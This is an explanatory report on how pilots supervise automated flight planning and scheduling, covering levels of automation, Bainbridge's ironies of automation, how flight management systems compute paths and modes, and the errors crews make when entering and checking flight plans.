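# Human supervision of automated planning and scheduling in aircraft and other safety-critical systems

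## What supervising an automated planner involves

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated machine, watches the result and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, and so do the people who run power stations and remotely operated vehicles. Early aircraft automation held one quantity steady, such as heading or altitude. Much of today's automation also plans. It may work out a route, propose a diversion to another airport, or put arriving aircraft in order. The person then supervises decisions as well as movements, and a bad decision can look normal on the instruments for a long time.

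Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much of the early work on supervisory control with remote manipulators in mind. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator and a computer could share control of an underwater vehicle's arms and sensors. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave the term a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer runs a control loop through sensors and actuators, while the person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then and receives information back. In the broad sense, the computer need only process data for display and turn general commands into detailed actions. In both senses an intelligent computer stands between the person and the process, and Sheridan and Hennessy compared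 it to a knowledgeable member of staff. The comparison is limited because a flight computer mostly carries out an order that makes no sense, whereas a good member of staff would question it.

### Loops within loops

Control means repeatedly measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting to shrink the difference. Planning means choosing which actions will reach a goal and in what order. Scheduling means assigning those actions times and shared resources, such as a runway, a railway track or a radio link.

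A descent with illustrative numbers shows how the control loops fit together. An airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet, and the air traffic controller wants it to cross a point at 11,000. The innermost loop controls the servo, a motor that moves a control surface. Many times a second, this loop compares the commanded angle with the actual angle of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, and corrects any difference. The autopilot is the next loop out. With the engines near idle, it holds 280 knots by pitching the aircraft. If the speed rises to 285, the autopilot commands enough elevator movement to raise the nose, and the aircraft slows over the next several seconds.

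The flight management system is the onboard computer that stores the route, predicts speed, altitude, time and fuel, and supplies the autopilot's targets. It also chooses where the descent begins. An airliner needs roughly three nautical miles to lose 1,000 feet, so losing 24,000 feet takes about 72 nautical miles, plus some distance for slowing down. The pilot makes decisions outside this automated process, such as choosing the destination, accepting a controller's restriction or deciding to go somewhere else. Controllers on the ground handle scheduling. If another flight has the runway until 14:32, the controller may give this one 14:34, and the plan must then meet that time too.

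Each loop takes its target from the loop around it and can do little to check whether that target is right. Suppose the controller clears the aircraft to 11,000 feet and the pilot enters 10,000. The flight management system computes a sound path to 10,000 feet, the autopilot holds the right speed along it, and the servo moves the elevator exactly as commanded. The aircraft breaks its clearance even though every inner loop works correctly. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the general pattern that as computers took over direct control, pilots made fewer wrong control movements but more often failed to act when they should have.

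*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" for blurring the difference between a control loop, through which instructions flow back to the machine, and an information loop, which only keeps someone informed. A pilot watching the airspeed during an automatic descent is in the information loop, but the control loop runs without them until they change a target or disconnect the autopilot.

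### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching (which this report calls instructing), monitoring, intervening and learning. Olson applied the list to the cockpit and asked what can go wrong at each step. A machine that plans as well as controls changes all five tasks.

The supervisor's planning consists of deciding what to control, how to judge success and what limits to respect. When a crew receives a clearance, for example, it works out which autopilot mode and entries will carry it out. When the machine builds the route, the person's role shifts towards stating the goal and knowing which factors the machine leaves out. A computer that has no data on a line of thunderstorms, for instance, may plan a route straight through it. Olson attributes bad plans to pilots either overlooking something they could have known, such as the fuel state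 or the weather, or misjudging how the automation will respond.

Instructing means putting the plan into a form the machine accepts. The typical error is a wrong altitude or waypoint, and its effect can be delayed. Olson points out that navigation data a crew enters before taxiing may not affect the flight until hours later, whereas a slip on the control column shows at once. A planner also derives other values from each entry, so one wrong digit can make the whole plan wrong but internally consistent.

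Pilots have to monitor both whether the aircraft is following the plan and whether the plan is still a good one. Displays of speed and path help with the first task but may provide almost no information for the second. The plan can also change in ways that nobody requested. Olson reports that in some flight management computers, changing the landing runway deletes all the altitude restrictions already in the route because they may no longer apply. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check for the changes they expect.

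To intervene, a supervisor has to judge the situation and whether the machine needs help. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares this to working through "a talented assistant". The supervisor must also choose which control loop to enter, whether by changing the destination, editing the route, setting a new speed or flying by hand. Flying by hand is not always possible. Olson notes that an automatic landing in very poor visibility requires more precision than a human pilot can achieve, so the crew must correct the automation by giving it further instructions. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot halfway down a descent also takes over the planning, and has to work out where the aircraft should be in five minutes.

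Learning is the least visible function. After each flight, the mental model that the pilot uses to predict the automation gets slightly better or worse. Olson warns that pilots who draw the wrong lesson carry it into their next plan. Automated planners make lessons harder to draw, because the same request can produce a different path when the wind and weight are different.

### Consent, exception and the ten levels

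Suppose the destination airport closes and the computer works out a diversion. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, so the new route waits on the screen until the pilot accepts it. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person objects, so the aircraft turns after, say, thirty seconds if nobody cancels. If the pilot is distracted, the aircraft diverts late under management by consent, while under management by exception it diverts without anyone having checked the new route.

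Which is better depends on how much harm a delay or a wrong action would cause and how long a person needs to judge the proposal. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of NASA design guidelines, discusses consent as an approach that requires the pilot's involvement. But a pilot can be involved without scrutinizing the proposal, for example by pressing "accept" without reading the route.

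Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale includes both arrangements. The table applies the scale, in the form that later became standard, to the diversion.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the pilot finds an airport and flies there |
| 2 | Lists all the alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the pilot approves |
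| 6 | Carries it out unless the pilot vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then informs the pilot |
| 8 | Carries it out, and informs the pilot only on request |
| 9 | Carries it out, and informs the pilot only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the pilot |

Level 5 is management by consent, and level 6 is the clearest example of management by exception. From level 7 up, the pilot can only undo what the machine has already begun.

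A single level of automation describes most equipment poorly, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore assign separate levels to four stages of a job, which are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew that is about to fly into terrain, rates high on the first two stages because it tracks the approaching ground and works out the danger. It rates lowest on acting, because the pilot has to pull up. Billings reports that accidents of this kind declined sharply after such systems were introduced in airliners in 1975.

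With the four-stage model, Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a test for designers. They argued that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it, so a designer choosing a level of automation should ask how it will affect the person's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill. Some researchers hoped that intermediate levels would work best. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored these levels in a dynamic control task as a way to keep the operator involved enough to notice problems.

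### The quarrel over levels

Two diversion planners can both be rated level 5 on the scale but differ greatly in the information and control they give the pilot. One might show the fuel remaining on landing, list the airports it rejected and let the pilot drag the route around a storm, while the other shows only an airport code and a button. The scale records who decides and who acts, but not how the pilot and the planner each find out what the other is doing, which is much of what a supervisor needs.

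This is the main objection to scales of automation, and much of a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* was about it. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises the contributions. Miller accepted that discrete levels can bring out some causes and effects, but argued that they lose the detail a designer needs about how person and machine negotiate a task. Naikar objected that a level describes who does what at one moment, and so leaves out who could do what when conditions change. Cummings saw no use for the scales in design beyond classifying systems. Jamieson and Skraaning criticised the evidence instead. They agreed with Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they found the gap between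 prediction and observation frustrating.

Defenders of the levels conceded some points. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that levels and stages are inputs to a trade-off model, which he thought could meet some of the criticism if researchers simplified parts of it and elaborated others. Roughly, the model holds that the more of a job the machine does, and the closer its share comes to deciding and acting, the better routine performance becomes and the worse people cope when the machine fails. Experiments could refute that claim if it were wrong. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, keeps the level to describe how much to automate, but adds the choices of which functions to automate and when, and allows the level to change during the task. Sheridan himself wrote in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for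 designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Kaber, whose paper opened the special issue with the criticisms, still recommends a levels scale for the first sketch of a system, and other methods once designers reach the details. That seems about right, because the scale is useful for describing what a machine may do without human approval but is a poor guide to what its screen should show.

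### Bainbridge's ironies

The most influential argument about the supervisor's position is older than most of this debate and takes up less than five pages. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck. Her central argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, in practice watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
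2. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of its present state.
3. People acquire and keep these things by using them.
4. While the automation works, the operator does not use them.
5. When the automation does hand over, something has usually gone wrong, and the task is harder than normal.

The operator therefore has the least practice when the job requires the most. By automating, the designer has left the operator with a task that only someone already in control could do well.

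Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a source on which little happens for only about half an hour. She also raised a problem that applies directly to automated planners. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors more precisely, nobody can check its reasoning as it goes. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designer installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

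Several of these steps can be tested empirically. To test whether skills fade without use, researchers could measure the same operators before and after months of mostly watching. Bainbridge's own evidence on manual control is less direct. She cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting while novices made it oscillate, and infers that an experienced operator who has only monitored may now perform like a novice. She also observed that manual operators came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Experimenters could test whether people need this current picture by varying how much warning they get before they take over. The half-hour limit on sustained attention came from artificial tasks, so whether it applies in a working cockpit also needs to be measured.

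Other steps in Bainbridge's argument do not necessarily hold for every system. It is close to true by definition that designers leave people whatever they have not automated, but her further claim that these tasks form an arbitrary collection, with little support for the operator, needs checking system by system. Operators lose practice only if their employers allow it. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is not possible.

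People can only partly check a computer that is better than they are at a task. A pilot cannot redo the flight computer's arithmetic but may know about a storm it has no data on. Bainbridge proposed making the computer decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance when the AI outperformed the people and raised it otherwise. These studies concern AI decision systems in general, so they apply only by analogy to a pilot approving a diversion.

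Bainbridge also reported findings that complicate her case. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions. They planned more during emergencies with the aircraft itself, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think. Her argument also does not imply that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. After ten years of highly automated two-pilot airliners, Billings found that accident rates were level or falling, although a new class of accidents had arisen from the interaction between crews and their automation.

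*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to her own profession. Human factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to limit variability in human performance, yet few of those measures would work if people did not adapt. Bainbridge had noticed a similar problem with written procedures. They cannot cover every case, so organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the most spending on operator training.

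## From autopilot to flight management system

Over about seventy years, designers automated the work of flying an airliner one task at a time. Each step relieved the crew of a task but gave them something new to check.

### The tasks handed over

Early aeroplanes were unstable, and a pilot worked constantly to keep the wings level. Billings traces attempts to automate this work to a device that Hiram Maxim patented in 1891, before anyone had made a powered flight. In 1914 the American aviator Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a stabiliser built around gyroscopes. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it, so the angle between the two shows how far the aircraft has rolled or pitched. The stabiliser moved the control surfaces to bring that angle back to zero. Pilots could take their hands off the controls, but they had to make sure that the gyroscope stayed correctly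 aligned.

Autopilots then became able to hold a heading, using a gyroscope, and an altitude, using a pressure sensor. The pilot chose the values and no longer had to steer continuously to hold them. But gyroscopes drift, so pilots had to reset the heading frequently against the magnetic compass. In some early autopilots, the same gyroscope drove the heading display in the cockpit. If it drifted, the aircraft flew off the chosen heading while the display still showed that heading.

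After the Second World War, radio beacons gave autopilots a reference outside the aircraft. A receiver can determine its bearing from a VOR beacon, and an instrument landing system transmits signals that mark a runway's centreline and glide path. Once the autopilot was coupled to these signals, pilots no longer had to steer by a needle, but they had to check that they had tuned the right station and that the autopilot had captured the signal. Bearings converge close to a VOR station, so aircraft with early couplings swerved as they passed over it, and Billings reports that pilots tended to go back to heading control there.

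Automatic landing, which airlines began to use in the 1960s, extended the coupled approach to the ground. Instead of raising the nose at the right moment before touchdown, the pilot now monitored whether the autopilot was still fit to land the aircraft and abandoned the approach if it was not. *757/767 Flight Management System* (Peal, 1980) lists all-weather landing with guidance along the runway after touchdown.

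Over oceans, where there were no beacons, crews had navigated by the stars and by estimating their position from speed, heading and time. Inertial navigation systems replaced these methods. They measured the aircraft's accelerations and added them up to calculate its position. According to *Contribution of Flight Systems to Performance-Based Navigation* (Miller, 2009), crews entered a series of waypoints, and the system calculated the heading, distance and arrival time for each. Airlines could then do without a navigator. Pilots had to check the coordinates they typed. They also had to watch for drift, because small errors in measured acceleration build up over a long flight.

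The fuel crisis of the 1970s led manufacturers to build computers that calculated economical speeds and altitudes. These were separate from the navigation computers, so the crew had to combine the results. Boeing merged the two into one flight management computer for its 767. An earlier flight management system was in service on Lockheed's TriStar in 1977, according to Ford's *FMS Achievements* (1982), but MITRE's *Introduction to VNAV* (2010) credits the Boeing 757 and 767 with the first full integration of lateral and vertical navigation, in the early 1980s. Even on those aircraft, the vertical part came later, after considerable engineering effort. Pilots no longer estimated time and fuel on paper, but they now had to keep a stored plan for the whole flight correct.

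These aircraft also flew without a flight engineer, the third crew member who managed the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and air systems. In July 1981 a US task force concluded that two people could fly an airliner as safely as three, and Boeing redesigned the 767 cockpit at short notice. The pilots took over the engineer's systems, with help from computers. The 767 displayed a message when a failure required the crew to act. Douglas went further with its MD-11. Its chief of operations for the aircraft described the policy towards the pilot as "don't tell him, do it", and the MD-11 reconfigures most failed systems by itself before alerting the crew.

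The task force had said that automation in one new two-pilot jet changed the number of the pilot's tasks but not their nature. Billings disagreed because pilots now had to understand and track the automation as well as the aircraft. He cited observations that automation reduced work during quiet periods but could add work during climbs and descents near airports, when crews were already busy. He could not tell whether this was inherent in automation or came from poor controls and displays.

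The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, put computers between the pilot and the control surfaces even in manual flight. Airliners had long used cables and hydraulics to carry the pilot's movements to the tail and wings. In the A320, a small sidestick sends electrical commands to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move. The computers also trim the aircraft, cancelling the steady control force a pilot would otherwise have to hold, and keep it within speed and attitude limits. Pilots therefore got less information from the feel of the controls and had to read more of it from displays.

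### How the computer turns a route into a flight

Airbus (2023) compares the flight management system (FMS) to a car's satnav, which is a fair comparison for the route. But an aircraft cannot stop to wait for a correction, and how steeply it can climb or descend depends on its weight, its speed and the air around it. The FMS therefore simulates the flight before guiding it. Walter's *Flight Management Systems* explains the calculation.

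The flight management system uses two databases. The navigation database holds airports, beacons, waypoints, airways and the published procedures for leaving and approaching each airport, and needs an update every month. The performance database holds the aircraft's drag, thrust, fuel flow and operating limits. To build a flight plan, the crew selects a runway, a departure procedure, airways, an arrival procedure and an approach, or loads a route that the airline has sent by data link. The crew also enters the aircraft's weight, the cruise altitude and the forecast winds and temperatures. Waypoints can have restrictions, such as a minimum altitude of 12,000 feet or a maximum speed of 250 knots.

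If the crew edits the route in flight, the computer makes the change on a copy of the route and predicts the flight along the edited route. The aircraft stays on the old route until the crew activates the new one, an arrangement called management by consent.

The waypoints do not yet make a path that an aircraft can fly, because it cannot turn a corner instantly. The computer draws a curve at each one with the formula

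turn radius = (ground speed)² ÷ (g × tangent of the bank angle),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 25 degrees of bank, an aircraft moving at 250 knots over the ground needs a radius of about 2.0 nautical miles, and at 300 knots about 2.8. Speed depends partly on altitude, and the altitude the aircraft can reach by a given waypoint depends on the length of the path, curves included. The computer therefore has to work out the horizontal and vertical paths together.

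For the vertical path it divides the flight into small steps and calculates each from the one before. Leaving out corrections for temperature and changing speed, the rate of climb is

vertical speed = true airspeed × (thrust − drag) ÷ weight.

With the engines near idle, drag exceeds thrust and the calculated rate of climb is negative. An aircraft flying at a true airspeed of 380 knots, or about 38,500 feet a minute, descends at about 2,000 feet a minute if its drag exceeds its thrust by 5.2 percent of its weight. A step of 1,000 feet then takes 30 seconds, and in still air the aircraft travels about 3.2 nautical miles. The computer subtracts the fuel burned from the weight and moves on to the next step. Repeating this over the whole route produces a predicted altitude, speed, time and fuel quantity for every point.

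Guidance is simpler. The computer compares the aircraft's position with the path and commands a bank angle based on how far the aircraft is to one side and the angle between its track and the path. Vertically, it similarly compares the aircraft's altitude with what it should be at the current distance from the next point. The computer sends roll and pitch commands to the autopilot and a speed or thrust target to the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power.

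All this depends on knowing the aircraft's position. The FMS estimates it from inertial, satellite and radio data, and calculates a margin of error around the estimate that should contain the true position 95 percent of the time. It warns the crew if the margin exceeds the limit for the airspace. Walter gives default limits of 2 nautical miles en route above 15,000 feet and 0.5 nautical miles on approach.

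### The price of a minute

Flying faster usually saves time but burns more fuel. Airlines set how the FMS weighs time against fuel with a single number, the cost index, which is the cost of time divided by the cost of fuel. Time costs include crew pay and maintenance.

Suppose that for one flight a minute costs $30 and a kilogram of fuel costs $1. The cost index is 30 kilograms a minute, so saving a minute is worth up to 30 kilograms of fuel. If a slightly higher cruise speed saves four minutes and burns 100 kilograms more, the airline gains, because four minutes are worth 120 kilograms. With a cost index of 20 they would be worth only 80, and the slower speed would be cheaper. A cost index of zero makes time worthless and gives the speed that uses the least fuel. (Manufacturers use different units, so the same number can mean different things in different aircraft.)

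The cost index is a simple example of setting a goal for a machine. The pilot enters one number, and the computer uses it to calculate speeds for the climb, cruise and descent. The number reflects only the costs that the airline has counted, and the speed display does not show whether that number was sensible that day.

When air traffic control needs an aircraft to reach a waypoint at a particular time, the crew can enter a required time of arrival, and the FMS looks for the cheapest speeds that will meet it. If the waypoint is 400 nautical miles ahead and the aircraft's ground speed is 450 knots, it will arrive in 53 minutes and 20 seconds. It must slow to about 434 knots to arrive two minutes later, or to about 391 knots to arrive eight minutes later. The lower speed may be too low for the aircraft's weight and altitude, in which case the crew would have to negotiate another time or fly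 a longer route.

### A top of descent, and a wrong wind

The top of descent is the point where the aircraft should leave its cruise altitude. For example, an airliner cruising at 35,000 feet that must be at 3,000 feet by a certain point near the airport must descend 32,000 feet, which takes 16 minutes at 2,000 feet a minute. At an average ground speed of 380 knots, it covers about 101 nautical miles in that time, so the FMS puts the top of descent that far before the point. With 50 knots more tailwind, the aircraft descends at the same rate but its ground speed is 430 knots, so the distance grows to about 115 nautical miles.

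If the tailwind is real but the crew has left the wind entry at zero, the aircraft starts down 101 miles from the point, about 13 miles late. It covers the 101 miles in about 14 minutes and, descending at 2,000 feet a minute, arrives about 3,700 feet too high. If the crew instead enters the wind from the opposite direction, the computer calculates the descent for a 50-knot headwind and a ground speed of 330 knots. The aircraft then stays at cruise altitude until 88 miles from the point and arrives about 7,400 feet too high.

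The FMS can reduce the effect of a wrong wind entry by blending the entered winds with the wind it measures. But at 35,000 feet it cannot measure the wind at 15,000, so it still relies largely on the entered winds for the lower part of the descent. If the aircraft pitches down to stay on the planned path, it gains speed, because the engines are already near idle and cannot slow it further. The pilot can extend speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag, or ask the controller for a longer route. The opposite mistake, planning for a tailwind that is not there, mostly wastes fuel by starting the descent too early.

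Pilots can check the computer against the rough three-mile rule, which gives 96 miles for this descent before allowing for wind. In a strong tailwind, a computed distance of 88 miles ought to look wrong, but the 101 miles that comes from leaving the wind at zero looks reasonable, so the smaller error is easier to miss.

### Modes and targets

A mode determines which target the automation tracks and which control it uses. In a descent, an autopilot can use pitch to hold either a speed or a path. If pitch holds the speed and thrust is fixed, the autopilot does not directly control the rate of descent. If pitch holds the path, thrust has to control the speed, but it cannot be reduced below idle.

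The table lists some common modes under their Boeing names, starting with the simplest lateral and vertical settings and ending with those that follow the FMS.

| Mode | Source of the target | What the automation holds | What is left to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading select | Mode control panel | A heading, by banking | The track over the ground, as wind pushes the aircraft sideways |
| Vertical speed | Mode control panel | A rate of climb or descent, by pitch | Thrust, which the autothrottle adjusts to hold speed |
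| Flight level change | Mode control panel | A speed, by pitch, with thrust fixed | The rate of climb or descent |
| Lateral navigation (LNAV) | FMS | The route, by banking | The heading |
| VNAV path | FMS | The planned vertical path, by pitch | Speed, within a tolerance |
| VNAV speed | FMS | A planned speed, by pitch | The vertical path |

Pilots set targets on the mode control panel and in the FMS. The panel, just below the windscreen, has knobs for heading, speed, altitude and vertical speed, and in its own modes a change takes effect almost at once. The FMS has a keyboard and a small screen between the pilots, and an entry there may affect a part of the flight an hour away. Billings counted about 50 pages of information on the MD-11's FMS unit. Controllers often give instructions that suit the panel, such as a turn to heading 120. When the pilot selects that heading, the aircraft leaves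 the FMS route, but the route remains in the computer. Predictions based on that route can be wrong until the aircraft rejoins it or the crew changes it.

The two sets of targets also interact. The altitude on the panel normally acts as a limit that vertical navigation may not cross, which keeps the aircraft within the controller's clearance if the FMS contains a lower altitude by mistake. But if the crew does not lower the panel altitude before the top of descent, the aircraft may continue in level flight even when the FMS plan is correct.

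Pilots read the mode annunciations on the main flight display to see what the automation is doing. An active mode is controlling the aircraft, while an armed mode will engage when its conditions are met. For example, a pilot who arms LNAV on a heading that does not meet the route has to steer towards the route before LNAV can take over. A lit button on the mode control panel is a less reliable guide. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) reports that, on some aircraft, the button shows that a pilot selected a mode even if the mode is not engaged.

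A mode may change because the pilot commands it or because the automation has reached a target, as when a climbing aircraft begins to level off. Walter describes a rule that starts this transition when the remaining altitude is less than a constant times the vertical speed. If the constant is 0.3 minutes, an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute starts to level off 600 feet below its target, and one climbing at 1,000 feet a minute starts 300 feet below.

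Other mode changes keep the aircraft within a limit. In the descent with the wrong wind, VNAV path pitches the aircraft down to stay on the profile, and the speed rises. When the speed exceeds the tolerance, a Boeing system can switch to VNAV speed, which controls the speed and lets the aircraft drift above the path. The display changes from PTH to SPD, and the aircraft will probably miss the next altitude restriction. The change is reasonable, but a pilot who does not notice it may still expect the aircraft to meet the restriction. Misunderstandings of this kind have contributed to incidents.

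Pilots and airlines told the FAA's team that there were too many modes, many with similar functions. None of the airlines that commented on this used them all, but every mode had at least one airline that wanted it. One proposal was to stop displaying brief transitions such as altitude capture, since pilots cannot select them directly. The team rejected this because the aircraft may respond differently to the pilot's actions during a transition. That seems right, because hiding a mode would shorten the list on the display without making the automation simpler.

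### Boeing and Airbus

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest manufacturers, use much the same navigation methods but give them different names and controls. Airbus calls the mode control panel a flight control unit, and its open descent mode closely resembles Boeing's flight level change. On an Airbus, a pilot typically pushes a knob to let the FMS manage a target and pulls it to select one by hand. Boeing generally uses separate buttons for the modes.

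Airbus and Boeing disagree more deeply about how much authority the pilot should keep at the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. In normal operation, the A320's computers block commands that would exceed certain limits, so in an emergency the pilot can pull the stick fully back without having to judge how much the wings can bear. The Boeing 777's controls become harder to move as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it. This lets the pilot go beyond the limit in a situation the designers failed to foresee, but it also allows mistaken commands. Billings worried that pilots who feel protected might pay less attention to the limits. The protection can also be narrower than they suppose, since the FAA found that some automatic systems could fly an aircraft below its stall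 warning speed.

Airbus and Boeing also differ over whether the controls should move to show what the automation or the other pilot is doing. Boeing's thrust levers move as the autothrottle changes the power, and its two control columns move together. The A320's levers stay still under automatic thrust, and one pilot's sidestick does not move with the other's. Airbus argues that a moving lever can mislead because it shows only the commanded thrust, which the engine may not be delivering. Airbus provides the information on its displays instead. Critics reply that pilots can sense a moving lever while looking elsewhere.

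Billings noted that the airlines flying the A320 did not seem to share the wider concern about its levers. The FAA team found strong opinions about the best mix of sight, sound and touch, but little credible data to settle it. The team's evidence came mainly from incident reports, published research and meetings with the industry, and these cannot show which design is safer. However, the team found concern about pilots losing track of modes for every aircraft type it examined, regardless of manufacturer.

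## Entering, changing and approving a flight plan

An airliner's route usually begins with the airline's dispatchers, who work on the ground and plan flights around weather, fuel and traffic. The crew loads or types the route into the FMS, and air traffic control clears the flight to follow it, often with changes. At each step, the plan in the FMS can differ from the one the controller cleared or the crew intended.

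*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) describes in detail how this happens. PARC and CAST, two US aviation bodies, set up the working group to update the FAA's 1996 study of cockpit automation. The group included the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and researchers. It reviewed accidents, incidents and ordinary flights, and interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

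### From clearance to execution

A departure clearance may reach the crew more than 40 minutes before the aircraft leaves the gate, or only just before. Some airlines let pilots enter the departure they expect before the clearance arrives. That leaves time for a proper check, but if the clearance differs, the crew has to notice, change the entry and check it again. Other airlines make pilots wait for the clearance, which pushes the typing and checking into a busy period.

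One pilot enters the new plan, the other checks it, and the crew then activates it. Any of these steps can fail. Some pilots misread clearances that arrived by data link, including one that listed both the departure the airline had filed and the one the controller had assigned. One crew entered a new departure correctly but never pressed the key to execute it, so they flew the old one.

Airlines also disagree about how the second pilot should check. At some, the pilot reads each item from the computer and looks for it on the chart or paperwork, while others have the pilot work in the opposite direction. The PARC/CAST group found that each side thought its own method was better. The direction probably matters. A pilot who starts from the computer can easily miss an altitude restriction that has dropped out of it, because nothing on the screen prompts a search. Starting from the chart reveals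 the missing restriction but makes it easier to overlook a waypoint that should not be in the computer.

### Valid entries that are wrong

A computer can reject an entry it cannot use, such as a waypoint name missing from its database. It cannot compare an entry with a spoken clearance or with what the pilot meant to type, so it will usually calculate a plan from any real waypoint or possible weight.

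Take an aircraft that weighs 300 tonnes, with illustrative numbers. The crew enters 200, a weight at which the same aircraft might really take off on a short flight with few passengers. The speed needed to lift off rises with the square root of the weight. If the pilot should raise the nose at 160 knots, the computer will instead give

160 × √(200 ÷ 300) = 131 knots.

At 131 knots the wings produce only about two-thirds of the lift they would produce at 160 knots with the nose at the same angle. When the pilot raises the nose at the lower speed, the aircraft stays on the ground and its tail may hit the runway. The PARC/CAST group cites Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340-500 that struck its tail at Melbourne in March 2009, as an example of a data entry error that could have killed people.

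Pilots can make the same kind of error with routes. One airline described a departure with two versions, one based on radio beacons and the other on waypoints that the FMS calculates. The two looked alike on the map. Pilots were tempted to load the wrong version and, when checking it, to overlook the unfamiliar waypoint names because the tracks and distances looked right.

Sometimes crews have no correct way to enter an instruction. Another operator told the group about an instruction to descend during the cruise and reach a certain altitude by a waypoint. One type of FMS could not handle this restriction, but it let crews enter it as they would for the main climb or descent. The entry looked right at a glance, but the predictions and guidance based on it were wrong.

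### How often entries go wrong

The group drew on four samples, which differ so much that their percentages cannot be compared directly.

| Sample | Size | How events got into it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 26 | Investigators published a final report by July 2009, and control of the flight path or energy played a part | Investigators may lack the data to identify a wrong entry |
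| Major incidents | 20 | As above, but the event fell short of an accident | Few cases, many of which ended well because the crew coped |
| Pilots' own reports | 734 | Pilots reported them to a US safety database between 2002 and 2007, and the group searched by keyword | Pilots choose what to report |
| Line observations | 9,155 flights | Trained observers recorded ordinary flights | They cover only the airlines that took part |

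The PARC/CAST group selected pilots' reports about managing the flight path, and in 60 percent of them somebody had made an error in using the flight management computer. Because the reports were selected this way, 60 percent is not the error rate for all flights. Almost 60 percent of the reports also involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route. The group concluded that the automation had generally followed its programmed path accurately, but that the path was wrong. Some of these deviations came from new departure procedures at Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth, which were introduced around the end of 2005, when the monthly count peaked, and later withdrawn because of the deviations.

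Two patterns stood out in the accidents that involved errors with the computer. Some crews programmed it incorrectly and did not check the effect on the aircraft's path or performance. Others programmed it at a bad moment, became preoccupied, and failed to abandon an approach that had become unstable.

The second pilot's check often fails to catch these errors because crews often don't complete it. In the line observations, this was so common that observers might rate a crew highly just for following the procedures. Incomplete checks also rarely led to trouble, because the databases are reliable and most entries are right. Suppose that one flight in 500 has an error that only this check would catch. A pilot who makes 400 flights a year and never checks will go more than a year, on average, before encountering such an error. During that time, the pilot will come to see the check as a waste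 of effort.

One airline called this a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train pilots out of it. The group compared the check to a seat belt, which makes a difference on very few journeys, so it doubted that stricter procedures or extra checks would solve the problem, especially when airlines also put crews under time pressure.

Observers saw better results when pilots told each other how they planned to use the automation, and this seemed to matter more than confirming entries. This is plausible because a pilot who knows the other's intention can compare the computer's plan with it, whereas confirming an entry may only show that both pilots read the same number. But the evidence is a correlation, and skilled crews may both brief more thoroughly and make fewer mistakes.

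### Changes are normal

One operator told the PARC/CAST group that only one flight in ten went as originally planned and entered. This estimate did not come from the line observations, but the observers did find that clearances often made flights more difficult. Many changes result from how authorities design routes. Published procedures include restrictions that keep aircraft apart at the busiest times, so controllers often remove them when traffic is light. They also offer shortcuts as a favour, without always realising how much reprogramming a shortcut may require.

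To study how crews cope, the group analysed more than 2,200 accounts that line observers had written about crews whose use of automation they rated as either outstanding or poor to marginal. About 30 percent of the low ratings before take-off were associated with a change to the expected departure, route or other clearance. During descent, approach and landing, controllers' interventions featured in only 16 percent of the accounts of poorly rated crews, but more than nine in ten of these cases had an adverse outcome.

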